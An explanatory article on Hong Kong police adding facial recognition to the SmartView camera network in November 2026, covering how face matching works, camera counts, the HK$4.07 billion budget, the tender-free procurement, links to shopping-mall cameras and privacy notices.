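# Facial recognition on Hong Kong's police camera network (SmartView)

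## What did Hong Kong switch on in November 2026?

On Monday 16 November 2026, the Hong Kong Police Force added facial recognition to SmartView (in Chinese 銳眼, "sharp eyes"). The programme, which began in April 2024, installs cameras in streets and other public places and links them with other bodies' cameras in one system. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with one or more stored faces and scores how alike they are. Officers can now give the system a picture of a suspect or missing person and have it search for that face in recorded footage or on live cameras.

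Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from the police, through a press briefing, remarks by the commissioner and a statement to a newspaper. The media relayed this with some confusion, above all about the number of cameras. The police have installed about 5,000 themselves. At the end of 2025 the whole system had more than 10,000 (nearer 11,000), including some 6,000 linked cameras owned by other departments and bodies. The government plans to have about 60,000 in 2028. *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026), by the city's public broadcaster, RTHK, distinguishes the police's own cameras from the whole system, using figures from the Security Bureau, the department responsible for the police.

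SmartView cameras stood in public places from the start, and the police were still testing facial recognition four weeks before the launch, as 周 (2026) reported in *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别*. Later reports often conflated the cameras with the facial recognition. Nieuws.nl's *Hongkong voert AI-gezichtsherkenning in op straat* (2026), for example, wrongly stated that some 5,000 cameras had had the new functions since 2024 and that the city was now extending them to public space.

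### What the cameras could already do

The network used AI before it had facial recognition. By October 2025, software was already monitoring crowds and reading number plates, according to The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025). Crowd software estimates how many people are in a picture, and a plate reader turns the characters on a number plate into text that officers can look up. Neither function needs an image of anyone's face, though a plate can be traced to a registered owner. Some launch reports made these functions sound new. The summary line of CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) included crowds and plates among the things AI "will be used" for.

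The police had talked about adding facial recognition to the cameras for more than a year. In RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (July 2025), an officer said investigators would enter a person's features and "ask the system if any camera captures that person". The police missed their target of starting by the end of 2025. In October 2025 Chris Tang, the secretary for security, told lawmakers that AI "will naturally be applied to people" and that this was "something we must do", but The Star noted that he gave no timetable. In February 2026 the police commissioner, Joe Chow, said he hoped to start that year or the next.

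### The political setting

Hong Kong is a city of about seven and a half million people on China's southern coast. Britain governed it until 1997, when it became a Special Administrative Region of China, with its own police, courts and legislature under "one country, two systems". In 2019 the city's government tried to pass a bill that would have allowed it to send suspects to mainland China for trial, and months of mass protest followed. The police arrested more than 10,000 people for taking part, according to *hong kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*, a report on the trade news site Biometric Update. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city that punishes secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. In March 2024 the city's own legislature added the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance,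 which covers treason, insurrection, espionage, sabotage and external interference. SmartView began in April 2024. The police list national security among the cameras' purposes, though the timing does not prove a connection between the ordinance and SmartView.

Chow commands the police force, which answers to the Security Bureau under Tang, who was police commissioner from 2019 to 2021. The Legislative Council (LegCo) approved the money for the expansion. Since 2021, a government-appointed committee has vetted everyone who wants to stand for election to LegCo, and the large opposition parties of the 2010s no longer hold seats.

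### How software recognises a face

The software first finds the faces in a picture, usually a single frame of video, then crops and straightens each one. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of photographs, turns each crop into a face template, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network until two pictures of the same person yield nearly the same list, even when the light, angle or haircut changes, and pictures of different people yield very different lists. Nobody chooses what each number stands for, and most have no meaning a person could put into words. They are not measurements such as the distance between the eyes.

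Comparing two faces then means comparing two lists. A common way is to treat each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For templates *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows. The result, called the similarity score, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the lists have nothing in common. *Hong Kong Police Force* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, calls the score "an estimate and not a confirmed identity". The company adds that dark or grainy pictures raise the error rate, which matters for street cameras at night.

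The software reports a possible match whenever a score exceeds a chosen cut-off, called the match threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A blurred picture of the wanted man might score 0.55 against his own photograph, so the system would miss him. A stranger who resembles him might score 0.63, so the system would report a false match. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the man but bring in more strangers, while raising it to 0.7 would exclude this stranger but miss more pictures of the man. No threshold avoids both mistakes as long as some lookalikes score higher than some poor pictures of the right person.

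The same facial recognition software can confirm one person's identity or search for a face among many. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face does the first, which specialists call one-to-one matching. It checks a user's claim to be the owner by making a single comparison with the template stored on the phone. A police search compares a wanted person's face with every face that passed a camera, or every face on a live camera with a list of wanted people, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. Suppose the threshold for a match is set so that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons (a figure chosen only for illustration). A thief then has a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking a stolen phone on the first try, but a search for one face among 100,000 passers-by will produce one false match on average, even if the wanted person was never there.

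SmartView searches for faces in two ways. In a retrospective search, officers look for a face in recorded footage. In a real-time search, the system alerts officers when a face they are looking for appears on a live camera. Both methods work by comparing templates, so the software must compute one for every face it examines, including the faces of people the police have no interest in.

### The briefing of 5 November

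The police presented the new function to reporters on Thursday 5 November. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung of the Operations Bureau said that following a person through camera footage by eye takes a lot of staff and time. He said the software would give the force "thousands of eyes", working 24 hours a day (The Standard, *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system*, 2026). The police expected all 60,000 planned cameras to be able to use the function by 2028 (陳, *警「銳眼計劃」閉路電視本月加入人臉識別功能*, 2026).

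Other remarks from the same briefing suggest a narrower use than checking every face on every camera all the time. *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a surveillance news digest by the anoni.net community, collects them. A senior superintendent told one outlet that facial recognition would not run around the clock and that an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use. A superintendent said that the force lacked the computing power to run it on all cameras at once but could analyse chosen cameras day and night. The compilers suggest that these statements are consistent if the system makes no routine comparisons across the whole network but can run continuously once an officer has approved a search. If this reasonable inference is right, the limit depends partly on hardware, and the force could buy more.

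The police gave an example from a trial in October, when a person in their eighties had left a care home and lost contact. Officers entered a photograph and found the person within an hour and a half of the report, according to press accounts in the same digest. 陳 said the tests also led to arrests. A single successful search shows that the function can work, but not how often the software failed or identified the wrong person during the trial.

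### Chow's remarks and the launch

At the time of the briefing, the police had promised facial recognition for November but had not named a day. The headline of 香港中通社's *香港“銳眼計劃”大升級 人臉識別本月下旬上線* (2026) put the launch in the last third of the month. It started slightly earlier, on Monday 16 November. Chow announced the date on Saturday 14 November, after a passing-out parade at the Police College, according to 中华网's *香港警方回应锐眼计划启用人脸识别 提升防罪效率* (2026).

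A reporter asked Chow whether the system could recognise somebody in a mask, and he did not answer directly. According to *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), he said the force would not disclose technical details or the system's limits because criminals could use them to escape detection. He added that the police could catch offenders whatever disguise they wore. Keeping quiet about which disguises work makes some sense, but the refusal as he worded it also covers information that would help an innocent person more than a criminal, such as the match threshold and how the software performs on poor pictures. His assurance about disguises concerned the force's ability to make arrests, which depends on much besides cameras, so it does not settle whether the system can recognise a masked face.

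Chow also described the function as protection for good citizens and surveillance of those who try to commit crimes, but the software has to process both groups before it can tell them apart. Whether this harms good citizens depends on what data the police keep and who may look at it. On Sunday he spoke about results against crime and public worries over privacy, and announced an expansion of police drone patrols, according to 星島日報's *警方銳眼AI人面辨識啟動在即 周一鳴強調成效與私隱保障並重* (2026).

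The function went live on Monday 16 November. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that Hong Kong had deployed it across its entire camera network; the Canadian outlet Noovo Info carried the full text in French as *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026). The day before the launch, the headline of 香港文匯報's *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026) said that more than 10,000 cameras would be able to recognise people. Given the superintendent's remark about computing power, these phrases are best read as describing where the police can use the function, not as evidence that it runs everywhere at once. The AFP report gave the 2019 protests and the security laws as background, and noted that China already uses AI widely in its surveillance systems, to the concern of human rights groups.

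### The statement of 18 November

Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, reported a statement that the police sent to the *Global Times* two days after the launch. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's publishing group. The police said that the network served to safeguard national security and public order, protect lives and property, and prevent and investigate crime. These purposes apply to SmartView as a whole. For facial recognition alone, a superintendent quoted after the 5 November briefing had named only two uses, tracing a crime and finding a high-risk missing person. Those uses can still include national security cases, because offences under the national security laws are crimes.

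The rest of the statement dealt with safeguards. A small number of trained officers may use the function, with a supervisor's approval each time and a log of every operation. The police will delete facial recognition data within 180 days. Officers will assess whatever the system flags and investigate by other means before acting on it, so the police treat a match as a lead, as CaraComp also advises. Zhao gives no count of searches, alerts or arrests from the first two days, and the cases the police had cited by then to show the function at work came from their own tests.

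## How did the camera network grow, and what will it cost?

SmartView began in April 2024 with 15 sets of cameras in Mong Kok, a crowded shopping and residential district in Kowloon. The Standard reported that the police had picked 615 locations across the city, mostly places with a lot of crime and pedestrians, and planned to start on the other 600 in the middle of the year. The police said the cameras had no tracking functions at that point.

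In January 2024 the government announced 2,000 new cameras for that year, and a senior official called the city's existing total "relatively small", according to a headline on Hong Kong Free Press' *smart lampposts* page. By mid-December the police had put up just over 600, which roughly met their own plan but fell about 70% short of the government's figure.

The police set another target despite the shortfall. In December 2024 Leung Ming-leung, the senior superintendent who later presented the facial recognition function to reporters, told a police complaints watchdog that the force planned up to 7,000 cameras by the end of 2027. The existing plan of 2,000 a year would have produced almost as many. He said the number "may be more", according to RTHK's *Police plan to put up 7,000 CCTVs in HK by 2027* (2024). He also said the cameras could record sound, though the police had not used this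 function so far.

In July 2025, the police had over 3,000 cameras installed and were aiming for 15,000 by 2027, The Standard reported. They were also fitting patrol vehicles with two cameras each and wanted 200 vehicles equipped by the end of the year. In the 2025 Policy Address, the city government's yearly statement of plans, its chief executive then announced that the network would grow by more than 20,000 cameras a year to about 60,000 in 2028. The published target had increased more than eightfold in under a year.

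Part of that jump probably comes from counting differently. The earlier police figure of 7,000 covered cameras they would install themselves, while the 60,000 include linked cameras. Information for Practice's *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year*, a repost of a Hong Kong Free Press report, counts both new cameras and connections to other departments' cameras in the 20,000 a year. The government's funding papers do not break down the 60,000 into new cameras and links to existing ones.

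A third phase, between 2028 and 2031, would take the network beyond 60,000 cameras by adding about 6,500, mainly for newly built neighbourhoods. In February 2026 the police commissioner, Joe Chow, called 60,000 only the initial stage and said, "The more cameras, the better," according to The Standard.

### Is the expansion on schedule?

The first phase finished on time. AFP reported almost 4,000 installed cameras in early October 2025, in a story published as Jamaica Observer's *Hong Kong to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025). On 19 October the government's news service reported more than 4,500 in *District governance* (2025). By the end of the year the police had reached the 5,000 they had aimed for in July, bringing the total to about 11,000 with the linked cameras. These final figures are from *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System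 under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), the paper in which the Security Bureau and the police asked LegCo for the money to expand.

SmartView gained its first 11,000 cameras in 21 months, or roughly 520 a month. The police plan to complete the second phase in March 2028, two years after its start. Reaching 60,000 cameras by then would mean adding about 2,000 a month during the second phase, nearly four times the earlier rate.

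There is little sign of that pace yet. In November 2026, seven months after the second phase was due to begin, The Standard still gave the total as more than 10,000 cameras and attributed it to the first phase. The newspaper 香港文匯報 gave the same figure. The police may simply not have released a newer count. Connecting one large department's system could also add thousands of cameras at once, so a slow first half-year would not show that the target is out of reach.

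香港文匯報 also repeated the goal of at least 15,000 cameras by the end of 2027, alongside the goal of 60,000 for 2028. Read literally, the two goals would leave 45,000 cameras to be added in a single year. More likely, 15,000 is the old target for the police's own cameras and 60,000 is the target for the whole network, but the article does not distinguish between them.

### The moving date for facial recognition

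The date for facial recognition slipped while the camera targets went up. Chris Tang, the secretary for security, first announced the function in a July 2024 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, when the police had only the 15 sets of cameras in Mong Kok. Ma's *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition* quotes him calling the function "a natural trend". The authorities were still examining the procedures, and Tang had no definite timeline, according to The Standard's *Police CCTV cameras to have facial recognition says security chief*.

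A year later the police set a target of the end of 2025, which they would miss. Tang sounded much less certain that autumn. When the lawmaker Benson Luk asked whether the growing network would have facial recognition, Tang replied that the police were studying what resources it needed, "what kind of technology to apply, and the order of priorities", according to The Standard's *Police consider facial recognition technology in expanding surveillance network*. A force planning to switch on facial recognition within three months would normally have settled these questions.

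When Chow moved the date to 2026 or 2027, he said the force already had the technical capacity and was working on the legal framework, officer training and public acceptance. Cheng, in *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year*, mentioned technical issues as well as legal ones. Chow also promised to tell the public before the function started, and the police held a briefing 11 days ahead. The function launched 28 months after Tang's announcement and ten and a half months after the missed deadline.

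Money and hardware may explain part of the delay. In July 2025 Leung said facial recognition could start "when our backend is ready", meaning the central computers that receive the cameras' pictures. In early 2026 the police were still asking LegCo for money to enlarge the video management system and build an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox". LegCo approved the money in March, and facial recognition started less than eight months later. The timing fits this explanation, but the police have not confirmed that facial recognition runs on the new equipment.

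### Do 5,000 cameras have facial recognition?

AFP correctly reported in Noovo Info that 5,000 cameras had been installed since 2024. Some other reports mistakenly gave that figure as the number of cameras that can recognise faces.

The figure of 5,000 is probably too high as a count of cameras with facial recognition built in. In July 2025 officers said that some SmartView cameras already had "front-end" facial recognition, meaning software inside the camera, which would stay inactive until the central system was ready. The Standard noted that Leung did not disclose how many. RTHK quoted him that same week as saying that "many" new cameras had it. Neither statement covers all the cameras, and officers added that they would decide where to use the function based on each camera's height and the surrounding light.

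The figure of 5,000 is probably too low a count of the cameras on which the police may use facial recognition. If central computers run the facial recognition, a camera needs a good enough picture but no special software, and it doesn't have to belong to the police. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), from the anoni.net community, relays a trade-press report that a superintendent said in November 2026 that officers can also activate the function on linked cameras. This would raise the upper limit to around 11,000, minus the cameras with poor pictures.

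Facial recognition is available on an undisclosed share of about 11,000 cameras. Because computing power is limited, only some of those cameras can search for faces at the same time, and the police did not say how many.

### Where the HK$4.07 billion goes

The government made its request public on Friday 13 February 2026, as reported in RTHK's *Govt plans to spend HK$4bn to beef up CCTV network* (2026). It asked for HK$4,066 million, about US$520 million, to build the second and third phases between the financial years 2026–27 and 2031–32. The first phase is not part of that sum. The funding paper divides it as follows:

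| Item | HK$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre connections | 1,311 | 32% |
| Services for designing and installing the system | 956 | 24% |
| Hardware (servers, cameras, storage, network equipment) | 893 | 22% |
| Software | 353 | 9% |
| Contract staff | 216 | 5% |
| Contingency | 203 | 5% |
| Supervision, testing, security audit and privacy impact assessment | 91 | 2% |
| Site preparation and wiring | 42 | 1% |
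| Training of officers | 1.2 | 0.03% |

Optical fibre is the largest item because every camera has to send large amounts of video data to the police without interruption. The smallest is training. The police emphasise trained officers as a safeguard for facial recognition, yet the budget for teaching officers to operate the whole system is HK$1.2 million over five years. The force may pay for training from other funds, so this figure does not prove that the training is inadequate. The paper includes the privacy impact assessment, a study of how a system affects personal data, in the same item as on-site supervision and equipment tests, and does not give its cost separately.

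The cost of facial recognition is also impossible to determine, because the software item does not list the analytics toolbox separately and the paper does not mention facial recognition by name. The police wrote instead that new functions would allow the "early identification of persons involved in serious crime or wanted persons".

The spending does not follow the pace of installation. The police plan to spend HK$1.9 billion by March 2028, when most of the new cameras should be in place. They plan to spend the other HK$2.17 billion, more than half the total, after that, while adding only 6,500 cameras. The most expensive year is 2031–32, at HK$1.12 billion, although the police expect the system to be in full operation by March 2031, just before that year begins. The budget includes no site preparation for 2031–32, so the money is very unlikely to be for new camera positions. It could be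 for final payments to contractors or for replacing equipment from the early years, but the paper gives no explanation.

Running the new phases will cost HK$73 million in the first year and HK$243 million a year from 2036–37. According to the paper, the cost rises because the number of cameras grows. That cannot fully explain the rise, because the largest increase comes in 2036–37, five years after the police plan to install the last camera. That year, the cost of hardware repair and maintenance rises from HK$56 million to HK$145 million, perhaps because maintenance included in the purchase price runs out or ageing equipment needs more repairs.

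### What does one more camera cost?

Tang defended the price on 24 February before LegCo's security panel, which examines policing matters. He said the cameras made up only about 1% of the cost, at roughly HK$1,000 each, and most of the money was for the fibre, the network and the system that handles the data (RTHK, *Govt seeks funding to expand CCTV system*, 2026).

The full cost per camera is far higher. Going from about 11,000 cameras to 60,000 and then adding 6,500 more means 55,500 additional cameras:

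HK$4,066 million / 55,500 = about HK$73,000 per camera

That is 73 times Tang's price for the device. Including running costs and police staff up to 2036–37 brings the cost to about HK$103,000 per camera. Both figures are averages across new and linked cameras. The police do not have to buy linked cameras, though they may have to pay to connect them, so a camera they install themselves probably costs more than the average.

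Tang's two figures give a rough estimate of how many cameras the police intend to buy. One per cent of HK$4,066 million is about HK$41 million, enough for some 41,000 cameras at HK$1,000 each. If so, the police would buy most of the additional cameras and link perhaps 15,000. But Tang was using round numbers, and if "about 1 percent" meant anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the police could buy between 20,000 and 61,000 cameras. The upper figure exceeds the whole expansion. Even the lower one is hard to reconcile with a target of 15,000 police cameras by the end of 2027, unless the police install very many in early 2028 or have dropped the older target without announcing it.

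His main point still holds. By his figures, cameras make up only about a twentieth of the hardware item, so cheaper ones would barely change the total. Once the fibre and servers are in place, each further camera therefore costs relatively little, which will make it cheap for the government to go past 60,000, as Chow already hopes to do.

### The government's own sum of costs and savings

The funding paper ends with a cost-benefit table covering the 11 financial years from 2026–27 to 2036–37. In HK$ million:

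| | |
|---|---|
| Building the second and third phases | 4,066 |
| Police staff for the building project | 195 |
| Running costs | 1,305 |
| Police staff for running the system | 129 |
| **Total cost** | **5,694** |
| Savings | 178 |
| **Net cost** | **5,517** |

The savings come to about 3% of the cost. They start in 2028–29 at HK$19.7 million a year, too little to cover even the running costs of at least HK$85 million a year. The total cost is about HK$760 for each of the city's seven and a half million people, or HK$69 each a year.

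The government will not get back even the HK$178 million, which the police call "notional" savings. The police estimated the value of the time officers now spend on tasks such as finding and watching footage. That time is spread across many people who also do other work, so the force cannot cut any posts and will give the officers other duties instead.

At the November briefing the police presented AI as a way to save staff and time, but by their own estimates the expanded network will cost more in staff than it saves. They expect it to free HK$19.7 million worth of officers' time a year. From 2032–33 it will need HK$25.7 million worth of police staff to manage it, and a further HK$26.5 million for contract workers. The estimate of savings may be too low, because it stays the same from 2028–29 onwards even though the network keeps growing, and facial recognition could shorten searches by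 more than the police assumed. But the savings would have to be about two and a half times the estimate to cover those two staff bills.

The table includes only working time as a benefit, however, so it does not show that SmartView is a waste of money. It leaves out the value of preventing a robbery or finding a missing person alive, as well as any loss of privacy. To break even, the expansion would have to bring about HK$500 million a year in benefits that the table omits. Whether it does depends on how much crime the cameras prevent or help to solve, and the paper gives only the number of cases in which they assisted.

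### How LegCo handled the request

The funding proposal took six weeks to pass through LegCo. The government submitted its documents on 13 February, the security panel discussed and supported the proposal on 24 February, and the Finance Committee approved it on 27 March.

Tang acknowledged that people might find HK$4 billion expensive but described the budget as "hyper-compressed" and said there was no room for reductions, according to The Standard, although it included HK$203 million for contingencies. Every item in the request to the Finance Committee was the same, to the thousand dollars, as in the version for the security panel. One of the few changes was to the number of cases solved with the system's help, which the police had updated to cover another month.

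Before the vote, lawmakers asked about costs, including the HK$26 million a year for staff, and whether the AI that the police bought might soon be out of date, according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026). The government answered that the system's value should not be "purely measured in monetary terms" and lay in its ability to prevent crime. This is a fair reply to the cost-benefit table if the cameras do prevent crime. On ageing software, the only reply TVB reported was that the system would include image analysis, which does not answer the question. The concern was reasonable because image recognition software improves quickly and the budget runs for six years. The HK$83 million for software in 2031–32 might pay for a renewal, but the paper gives no purpose for that sum.

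Chow had spoken about facial recognition on television nine days before the panel met, and Tang told the panel that the expanded system could use it to track criminals' movements. But the paper lawmakers voted on did not name facial recognition or give a price for it. The paper also contained no error rates and no rules for using it, which are hard to demand after the money has been spent.

### A contract without an open tender

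In the same paper, the police told LegCo they would choose the supplier by "direct engagement". Normally, a government department publishes its requirements, companies submit competing offers, and the department picks one using stated criteria. Under direct engagement, the police choose one or more companies and negotiate with them.

They based this on an unpublished "geopolitical risk assessment". They argued that because SmartView concerns national security, they needed a reliable supply of parts, protection of the data and equipment compatible with the first phase. Tang told the panel that geopolitics must not affect the purchase and supply of equipment. He probably meant foreign sanctions or export controls. If a foreign government banned a company from dealing with the Hong Kong police, the force could lose access to spare parts and software updates for a system it uses every day.

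The police had made the same move less than a year earlier, in June 2025, when they dropped an open tender for a new communications system and decided to approach suitable suppliers directly. Ng's *Hong Kong police drop public tender for IT revamp amid geopolitical tensions* put the system at HK$2 billion or more. Tang said then that the government could still use tenders for goods without national security implications, according to RTHK's *Security risks put paid to communications tender* (2025). That excludes the camera network, which he regards as crucial to national security.

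Any force that depends on foreign technology has reason to worry about supply. The police could still have invited offers from several companies that passed a security check, and perhaps they did so in private. But without published offers, lawmakers had only Tang's assurance to judge the HK$4 billion against. The wish for a "stable interface" with the first phase also gives an advantage to the companies that built it, and that advantage will grow with every camera they add.

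The police expected to award the contract in April 2026. Neither of the two LegCo papers names a supplier, and neither does RTHK's report on the panel meeting or TVB's report on the vote. One possible reason is the safety of the supplier's staff. In August 2019 protesters in Kwun Tong tore down "smart" lampposts that they suspected were used for surveillance, and a technology firm left the lamppost programme after threats to its staff, as Hong Kong Free Press reported at the time. Protecting employees is a good reason to be careful about publicity, but without the supplier's name outsiders cannot check how its software has performed in independent tests of facial recognition, or whether other police forces have had trouble with it.

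## Whose cameras are linked, and how do shopping malls come in?

At the end of 2025, more than half of the cameras in SmartView, about 6,000, did not belong to the police. Their owners had installed them to guard buildings and manage crowds, and the police later connected them to the system. The police have not published a count for each owner, so outsiders have to work out the breakdown from scattered statements.

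In July 2025 the police were still in talks with the Transport Department, the Housing Department, the Leisure and Cultural Services Department (which runs public sports centres and parks) and the MTR Corporation, the mostly government-owned company that runs the railway. RTHK reported that the police planned to start connecting other bodies' cameras "in the coming months" and hoped to finish in two to three years. If they started on schedule, they connected all 6,000 in about five months, or about 1,200 a month. They installed roughly 2,000 cameras of their own in the same months, or 400 a month, so linking is evidently the faster way to expand the network.

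The March 2026 paper to the Hong Kong Legislative Council listed tunnels, the common areas of public housing estates, recreation and sports venues, the airport and the border crossings as further places for the second and third phases. By 18 October, Chris Tang, the secretary for security, had said that the police had already connected cameras at the airport, on the railway and in public housing estates, according to 陳嘉明 of METROHK.

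| Cameras | Status | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|
| MTR railway | Linked | Tang, October 2026 |
| Airport | Linked | Tang, October 2026 |
| Public housing estates | Linked | Tang, October 2026 |
| Tunnels | Planned | Police, March 2026 |
| Recreation and sports venues | Planned | Police, March 2026 |
| Border crossings | Planned | Police, March 2026 |
| Shopping malls | First ones due by the end of 2026 | Police, November 2026 |
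| Industrial buildings and commercial towers | Police to study whether it is feasible | Police, July 2025 |

The police may have completed some of the planned links since March. "Linked" is also vague. Tang's remark would be true whether the police could see every camera at the airport or only a dozen in the arrivals hall.

### From paperwork to a search at the desk

Suppose a robber walks out of a mall, takes a train and goes into a housing estate. If the cameras aren't linked, an officer has to ask three owners for recordings, look through each set and piece together the route, which the police called "time-consuming and strenuous" in the funding paper. To get a mall's footage, the officer had to go there in person and fill in forms, according to a Sing Tao Headline report relayed in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. The officer also had to find somebody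 who could operate the mall's equipment, as 森焱 (2026) noted in *警方「銳眼」月內加人臉識別 至少 4 商場同意接入閉路電視*. Once the cameras are linked, the officer can search all three sets of footage from the office.

This is a real gain for an investigation, especially in the first hours. But the paperwork also protected people in the footage, because the camera owner knew about each request and could notice if officers asked too often or for odd reasons. With a link, police officers check other police officers instead. According to the Chinese version of the same digest, the police said that before officers call up footage, they must show that they cannot do without SmartView and that the cameras and times they want fit the purpose of the investigation. Both tests are sensible, but it is unclear whether an owner finds out that somebody has searched its cameras.

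Leung Ming-leung, the senior superintendent who has presented most of these plans, said in 2025 that other bodies' camera systems may have different specifications, so the police may need to upgrade them or install equipment to connect them. In November 2026 he said that the pictures travel over a dedicated optical fibre network, that information security has to meet the government's highest standard, and that he considered the risk of hackers stealing data quite low. The dedicated network protects the pictures on their way to the police but does little to protect the recorder in the mall's own control room, which the owner's staff or contractors still look after. The funding paper does not say who pays for the connection when the owner is a private company.

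The links also don't have to be live. Tang said in the October interview that the police might need a live connection at crime black spots, and that whether to connect a mall around the clock would depend on the circumstances, 周 reported for the mainland Chinese news site Guancha. Officers can use facial recognition on linked cameras as well as their own. They can search a mall's recordings without a live link, but they need one to get an alert while the suspect is still in the building. 周 thought that combining live links with facial recognition could turn the system from one that gathers evidence after a crime into one that finds people as they move about.

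### The first four malls

In July 2025 Leung said the next step was to link cameras in malls, industrial buildings and commercial towers, and he was confident that the private sector would cooperate. In February 2026 the police commissioner, Joe Chow, said that some groups had responded well and that he expected several malls to join within the year, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*. Cheng reported that busy and strategically located malls would come first. A month later the police were still "exploring" the idea with commercial organisations, according to the funding paper. By 18 October the talks were in their final stage, according to Tang, and at the briefing on 5 November the police said the first malls could be connected by the end of the year.

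The names of the malls came out through unnamed sources. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, listed four, and RTHK reported the same four as having agreed:

| Mall | Owner |
|---|---|
| Olympian City, West Kowloon | Sino Group, a property developer |
| Tuen Mun Town Plaza, Tuen Mun | Sino Group |
| Kwai Chung Shopping Centre, Kwai Chung | Hong Kong Housing Authority |
| Sierra Life, Fanling | Hong Kong Housing Society |

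Only the two Sino Group malls belong to a private developer, so much of the coverage was only partly right to describe this as SmartView's move into private malls. The Housing Authority is the public body behind most of the city's public housing, where the police have already linked cameras, and the Housing Society is a non-profit organisation that builds subsidised homes. The Sino malls are still the more important precedent, because most of the city's large malls belong to companies like Sino.

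By 8 November the police had not announced that any mall was connected, according to the anoni.net digest. It is unclear whether any has joined since. Facial recognition went live on 16 November, six weeks before the police's own target date for connecting malls.

### Can a mall refuse?

Malls can probably refuse to take part, though the clearest statement on this is ambiguous. The Standard reported Chow as saying that participation was "not mandatory for all malls" because the collaboration would be based on public safety considerations. This could mean that any mall is free to refuse, or that the police will ask only the malls where they think cameras would help. The long talks and the reports of malls having "agreed" fit the first reading better.

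Mall owners have said very little. On 20 October The Collective HK, a local news outlet, asked the groups behind 16 malls whether they would take part and whether they would put up extra notices. Two replied that they had no further information, and several others, including Sino Group, did not reply. Just over two weeks later, RTHK reported that two of Sino's malls had agreed to take part. The police described the response from malls as very positive. Owners who take part benefit because their staff no longer have to deal with officers who come to ask for footage.

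Any choice about linking a mall's cameras belongs to the mall's owner. Shop tenants and their employees, who may spend ten hours a day in front of the cameras, have no published role in the decision. Shoppers can go elsewhere, but only if they know the mall is linked.

### Who tells the shoppers?

The police put up notices near their own cameras. For linked cameras, a notice goes up "at the discretion of the property owner", according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page. In October Tang said that telling the public was still under discussion and might not be necessary. At the November briefing the police settled on encouraging, but not requiring, malls to put up SmartView signs.

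Sing Tao Headline reported that malls already have signs saying that cameras are in operation, so the police concluded that they did not have to insist on a SmartView notice under every camera. They first consulted the Department of Justice, which advises the government on law, and the Privacy Commissioner's office, which supervises Hong Kong's personal data law.

A notice at each entrance would be enough in a mall with hundreds of cameras, where a notice under every one would be excessive. The existing signs are a poor substitute because a shopper who reads that a mall has cameras will probably imagine a security guard watching screens, not a police officer across town who can search the footage for a face.

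The police count deterrence among SmartView's purposes, and linking a mall's cameras to the police adds no deterrence if people do not know about the link. Signs in some malls would show offenders which other malls to prefer, which is an argument against posting them, but the police accept that drawback in the street, where they mark their own cameras.

### The Privacy Commissioner's view, as told by the police

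The police said their legal team and the Privacy Commissioner's office had both assessed the mall connection and found that it complied with Hong Kong law, according to Hong Kong Free Press and the broadcaster i-CABLE. An officer told i-CABLE that the commissioner saw "absolutely no problem" (the digest's translation) with it under the law or the regulations. The newspaper am730 reported that the police had also asked a third party to review the arrangement.

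According to the digest, a search had found no account from the commissioner by 8 November, but the office's page of press releases could not be opened, so a statement may exist. Without one, it is hard to know what the commissioner approved. The officer's remark could cover sending a mall's pictures to the police, searching them for faces, or both.

The office's October 2025 guidance on cameras is more cautious, though it is general and older than the mall plan. The office wrote that the public does not normally expect facial recognition or the tracking of individuals, and that anyone who uses them needs a strong justification. The police could well answer that solving a robbery is such a justification. The guidance still fits poorly with the rule on notices, because people most need to be told about things they do not expect.

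The office has spoken publicly about facial recognition elsewhere. On 13 November, eight days after the police briefing, it announced a check of the facial recognition gates at Laguna City, a private housing estate where more than 8,000 households may be affected. It began the check on its own initiative, according to the anoni.net community's *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026). The estate's management company has promised notices and information sessions before the gates start working, but visitors to a linked mall can't count on either. The police say they consulted the office beforehand, and it may have raised its concerns about the malls in private. Still, the public can read the office's position on the Laguna City gates but knows its position on the malls only from the police.

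### Is a mall a public place?

The police promise on their SmartView page that cameras "installed under this Scheme will only capture public places". Read literally, this does not cover linked cameras, because their owners installed them for other reasons. At the November briefing the police again said that the cameras film only public places, but it was unclear from the reports whether this included mall cameras.

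The police seem to treat a place as public if anyone can enter it, even if it is privately owned. In 2025 Leung spoke of "public places captured by private properties", meaning places such as malls. That description is reasonable for an atrium or a row of shops, where anybody may walk in and nobody expects to be alone. It is less reasonable for the loading bays, staff corridors and management offices where malls also have cameras, and even a camera in a public corridor may show who goes into a clinic. The funding paper refers to integrating "suitable" cameras, so the police may intend to leave some out, but they have not published what makes a camera suitable.

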